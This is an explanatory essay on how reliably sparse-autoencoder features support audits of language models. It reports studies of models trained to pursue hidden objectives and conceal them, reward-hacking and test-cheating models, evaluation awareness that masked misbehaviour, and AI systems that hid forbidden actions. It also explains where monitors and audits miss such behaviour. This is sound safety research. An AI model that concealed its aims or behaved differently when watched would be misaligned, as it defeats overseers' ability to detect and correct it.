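An auditor can use a single dictionary to support the claim that a latent contributes to a model's behavior. Suppose a latent fires while the model falsely tells a customer that a refund is on its way, and the model stops doing so when the auditor removes the latent's contribution. Because the experiment changed the model's own activations, the result is a fact about the model and would hold even if no other seed produced the same latent.

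The experiment needs controls because a large enough change to the activations can disrupt almost any behaviour. Removing random directions of the same strength shows how much of the effect comes from the disturbance alone, and testing unrelated prompts shows whether the model still works normally.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* ranks three checks by how much causal evidence they provide. Comparing a latent's decoder with a known direction takes the least effort, but a latent can match almost perfectly and never fire. Running inputs that contain the feature shows whether the latent fires on them, but it may also fire on many other inputs. If removing the latent has an effect specific to the feature, that supports using the latent as a monitor. Even then, the auditor doesn't know what strengthening the latent would do, or whether the result holds for unfamiliar inputs.

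In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, partly random SAEs edited behaviour about as well as fully trained ones, so a successful edit doesn't prove that a latent labelled "deception" is the model's own unit for deception. For an auditor, a claim such as "removing this direction cut false promises from 40% to 5% of test conversations" is safer than "we found the deception feature".

Without an intervention to test what a latent does, an auditor can treat its firing only as a reason to investigate further. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is deceptive, and the latent fires on 90% of deceptive conversations and 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would fire on 90 deceptive ones and 999 non-deceptive ones, so only about 8% of the conversations it flagged would be deceptive. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* recommends using SAE latents only to select cases for closer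 review, alongside filters on the model's output.

### "No feature for X exists"

One dictionary without a "deception" latent is weak evidence that the model has no such feature, so the auditor might train several. If each run independently has a probability p of containing a given feature, the chance that at least one of n runs contains it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Reappearance probability p | Found in at least one of 5 runs | Found in at least one of 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
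|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.999 | over 0.999 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 299 |

A few runs are enough to find features that recur fairly often, but not the least stable ones. The auditor can also state a detection limit, which is the lowest reappearance probability at which a given number of runs has a 95% chance of finding a feature. The limit is 0.26 for ten runs and 0.45 for five.

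These figures overstate an auditor's chance of finding a feature, because runs with different seeds can all miss the same features. The reappearance probabilities that Gerasimov and colleagues measured, for example, cover only the effect of the seed. If the training text has no examples of a certain kind of deception, every run will probably miss it. Suppose that every run misses 60% of the possible deception features for reasons like this, and that the other 40% each appear in 75% of runs. The average probability is 0.30, but five runs would find a feature only 40% of the time, not 83%, and further runs would add almost nothing. Varying the dictionary size, training text and layer as well as the seed makes it less likely that every run will miss the same features.

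A second bias arises because researchers can measure reappearance only for features they have already found. Imagine a model with 100 features that each appear in 90% of runs and 900 that each appear in 5%. One run would find about 90 of the common features and 45 of the rare ones. The average probability of appearing in another run is 0.62 for these 135 features, but only 0.06 for the 865 that the first run missed.

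Real dictionaries also keep producing new latents. Judging by Paulo and Belrose's nine Pythia SAEs, an auditor who had already searched eight dictionaries could expect about a third of the latents in a ninth to be new. Each extra dictionary adds false alarms. If each of ten "deception" latents fires on 1% of harmless conversations, together they could flag up to 10% of those conversations.

Sometimes the SAE fails to reconstruct the part of the activation that contains the information, so no latent can represent it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained linear probes to detect harmful requests. On unfamiliar data, probes given an SAE's reconstruction did significantly worse than probes given the original activations.

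If the auditor has labelled examples of X, a linear probe is a better way to look for X than training another dictionary with a new seed. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about X, although the model may not use it. A failed probe is some evidence that the model doesn't represent X, but the model could still represent it in a way that a linear probe can't detect, at another layer, or only in situations that the examples don't cover.

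### "This feature will fire whenever the model does X"

This claim can fail even if the latent appears in every dictionary, because feature absorption can create the same kind of gap in every run.

The experiment by Smith and colleagues shows how large the problem can be for a concept that matters to safety. They used a 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, instructions designed to get round a model's refusals, and some of the harmless ones quoted harmful text but asked only for something like a word count. They trained detectors on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with new jailbreaks.

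An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A detector using only the best SAE latent didn't separate even the training examples well. A detector using about 20 latents fitted the training data and worked on similar requests, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the SAE had failed to learn a "harmful intent" feature, or whether the model has no single feature for it and the probe combines many related ones. In either case, an auditor who relied on one latent with a convincing label would have missed many harmful requests.

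To test the claim, the auditor needs examples of X that played no part in finding or labelling the latent. If the latent fires on all of 50 such examples, the true miss rate could still be as high as 6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 examples without a miss. These limits apply only to cases similar to those tested. A latent that fires on every lie about refunds may miss lies about test results, so the auditor should report results for each kind of case separately.

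A claim that a latent fires "whenever" something occurs also covers situations nobody has tested. Random-seed tests do not measure robustness to optimisation, so they cannot show that a latent would keep firing in a model under pressure to hide its aims.

### "The last version's audit still holds"

A model update can change when a latent fires even if the old SAE still reconstructs activations well, so the auditor has to repeat the tests on the new version. The old labels may still save some work, as they did when Ognev and colleagues added new models to their shared dictionary.

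Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose another way to reuse labels. They train a dictionary of 65,536 latents on a panel of four chat models and label it once. They then add a new model in two steps:

1. Run the panel and the new model on the same text. The panel's activations determine the latent values, and a linear map turns these values into a prediction of the new model's activations. This gives every labelled latent a direction in the new model.
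2. Subtract the prediction from the new model's actual activations, and train a second, smaller SAE on what remains.

The labelled latents capture what the new model shares with the panel. The second SAE, which Wu and Che call the residual channel, is meant to detect what is unusual about the new model.

Wu and Che tested the method on Mistral and Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, leaving each model out of the panel used to test it. They used LoRA fine-tuning to plant three hidden objectives in each model: promoting an invented dessert brand, arguing for Ptolemy's astronomy, and promoting the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The latent for the planted objective ranked first in the residual channel in all six runs, three seeds for each model. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder on Mistral, and the best relevant latents ranked 12th and 9th, respectively.

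Wu and Che then suppressed the six most relevant directions while the models wrote their answers. The planted behaviour fell from 100% of test answers to none, and never appeared in answers to the control prompts. Changing only how the models processed the prompt had no effect. They warn that suppression can also make answers generic, so they treat it as a diagnostic tool rather than a repair.

This is good evidence that the directions affected the planted behaviour, but weaker evidence that the method would discover an unknown objective. Wu and Che ranked the latents by comparing answers that showed the objective with answers that did not, and every test prompt triggered it. Anyone reading those answers would already have noticed the dessert brand. An auditor who doesn't know which prompts trigger a behaviour can't make that comparison.

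The reused labels also have a limitation, because the panel determines the latent values. If the new model lies in response to a prompt that the panel models answer honestly, the panel's "deception" latent may stay inactive even though the new model is representing deception. The difference should then appear in the residual channel, which has no labels yet. The method will also treat a fault as normal if every panel model shares it.

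The labels cover much more of some new models than of others. The panel's latents explained 41% of the variance in Mistral's activations but only 27% in Qwen's. When Qwen was part of the panel, they explained 47% of its variance, so much of Qwen's shortfall comes from leaving it out.

In Qwen's residual channel, Wu and Che found latents for continuations that justified emergency powers and media suspensions. Suppressing them lowered Qwen's refusal rate on political prompts from 100% to 64%, and the share of its answers on social issues that emphasised law and order from 100% to 42%. Responses to 100 control prompts about subjects such as mathematics and recipes hardly changed, but these controls can't show whether the latents concern this particular framing or politics in general. Wu and Che also note that the same latents might have looked ordinary in a panel with more closely related models.

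They did not test successive releases of one model. An auditor could add the previous release to the panel so that the residual channel concentrates on what the update changed. The auditor would still have to recheck the old labels and alarm thresholds.

### How features have helped in real audits

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind auditing game. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers are scored and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. The methods studied in the game included SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The result shows that auditors can uncover a concealed objective, but it doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

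Sheshadri and colleagues measured that contribution on a larger set of models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

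The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. SAEs helped little on any type of model. The best tool raised the success rate to 58%. It used a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue, and did not look inside the model.

SAEs did help in one case. On a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 investigations without SAEs and 8 of 16 with them. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about specific policies, which confirmed the bias. With other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations.

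The dictionary is only part of the reason for the low overall score. In a model trained to cheat on programming tests, the SAE produced a latent for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, much weaker than today's best models, and a stronger investigator might use the same clue better. The SAE tool also read activations from only 50 generic prompts, on which some behaviours would never appear. It used a public SAE for Llama rather than one trained on each altered model, so the dictionary could lack features that the extra training created.

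At these success rates, a clean audit is also weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and an audit finds 58% of such behaviours without any false alarms. A clean audit would then lower the chance of a hidden behaviour from 10% to about 4.5%. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22%, so a clean audit would lower the chance only to about 8%.

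Audits of released models have used features mainly to investigate a specific suspicion. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) discusses evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how SAE latents related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, fired more often as training went on. Researchers then steered the model along these latents' directions. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, suppressing these directions made the model mention tests much less and, in some cases, misbehave more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

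This audit used an intervention to support a claim about influence, but a simpler method led to the same finding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests until researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, which raised the misalignment rate to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one.

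In 2026, Anthropic used SAE features in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, alongside activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, and attribution graphs, which trace which internal parts contribute to an output. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*, another method, which translates activations into sentences, revealed evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 had not put into words.

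In the Claude Mythos Preview audit, latents for manipulation and concealment led to suspicious transcripts. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the system card, says that the SAE covered only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, at one point late in the model's training. *Section 4b*, from the same summary, describes periodic monitoring during this training, so the SAE may have been applied to versions of the model it was not trained on. A latent's failure to activate was therefore much less informative than an activation, which the transcripts could confirm.

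### Are SAEs worth using for audits?

Sceptics argue that SAEs are least reliable where auditors need them most. Features for dangerous behaviour may be rare in ordinary text, and rare latents recur least often across seeds. Training the SAE on more examples of the behaviour doesn't always help. Smith and colleagues added their probes' training requests to the SAE's fine-tuning data, but this made no significant difference to detection.

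Their results also make it harder to justify using an SAE when the auditor already knows what to look for, because a linear probe worked better and took less compute. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* after finding that simple methods could match SAEs at tasks such as spotting poor-quality data. They did not rule out that SAEs might be useful for other tasks.

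Google DeepMind's safety team found "primarily negative results" when it applied SAEs to practical tasks, according to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026). The team moved most of its interpretability effort from SAEs to other work, including probes that now help detect misuse of Gemini. It still released Gemma Scope 2, a public collection that includes SAEs, for other researchers.

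Some researchers think auditors don't need a learned dictionary. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model's own neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe. A list of a model's neurons would not depend on the random seed used to train a dictionary, but the neurons' labels could still be wrong, several neurons might represent one concept together, and an update to the model could change what each neuron does.

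Defenders can reply that these criticisms matter less when an auditor needs only a general picture of a model. Any seed may give much the same picture, because the stable latents carry most of the function and even the unstable ones lie in a region that recurs across seeds.

Auditors don't need a canonical list of features to make discoveries either. If a latent suggests a hypothesis the auditor would not otherwise have considered, and other tests confirm it, it doesn't matter whether the latent would reappear. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from the team that reported the negative results, calls SAEs a powerful tool for discovery. Its examples include finding that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and extracting a hidden goal. Smith and colleagues found that SAEs quickly revealed accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless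 prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets. They corrected these differences before training the probes, so the probes also benefited from the SAE.

The evidence that SAEs help auditors discover behaviours comes mostly from success stories, which don't show how often SAEs suggest nothing useful. *AuditBench* counted failures too, and found that SAEs added little on average. Its planted behaviours may differ from those that arise naturally, so it is still unclear how much SAEs help with discovery. But an auditor who already has labelled examples of the behaviour should start with a probe.

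Anthropic still uses SAEs, though complete decomposition is no longer its main goal. *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls SAEs "a valuable tool" and presents a new variant. In December, Lindsey gave two reasons why looking inside models had become more urgent. First, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read text may miss more. Second, Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" during these incidents.

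An auditor investigating a known incident tries to find what influenced the model's action, and can test a candidate latent by removing it and rerunning the situation. Of the claims an auditor can make about a latent, the claim that it influenced a particular action depends least on whether another SAE would have learned the same latent. But a monitor that must catch every future incident needs a latent that fires each time and continues to do so after updates.

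### What an auditor can report

Readers of an audit can judge its claims only if they know how the auditor tested them. A useful report would include:

- Seeds and widths: how many SAEs the auditor trained, their sizes and training data, and how many contained the latent. For a claim of absence, the report should also give the detection limit and state whether the runs shared data or starting weights.
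- Chance baselines: the scores that random dictionaries get on the same similarity measure, and the results of the same procedure on a copy of the model with random weights.
- Recall tests: how many known cases of each kind the latent caught and missed, how often it fired on harmless look-alikes, and how a linear probe did on the same data.
- Interventions: how much the behaviour changed when the auditor removed or strengthened the latent, what random directions of the same strength did, and whether unrelated abilities suffered.
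- Repetition after updates: the same recall tests and interventions on the new version, with a fresh alarm threshold. If the auditor trains a new SAE, a second seed on the old version shows how many latents would have changed anyway.

An auditor with a limited budget doesn't need every check for every claim. Recall tests and interventions on a single SAE are enough to support a modest claim about a particular latent. Training SAEs with many seeds is worthwhile mainly when the auditor wants to report that something is absent.

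An auditor may learn more by planting known behaviours in copies of the model than by training another SAE, because planting them tests the whole procedure, including the investigator. If the audit finds only three of ten planted behaviours, finding nothing in the real model is weak evidence that nothing is there, however many seeds the auditor used. Finding all ten would make that result more convincing, though behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that arise on their own.
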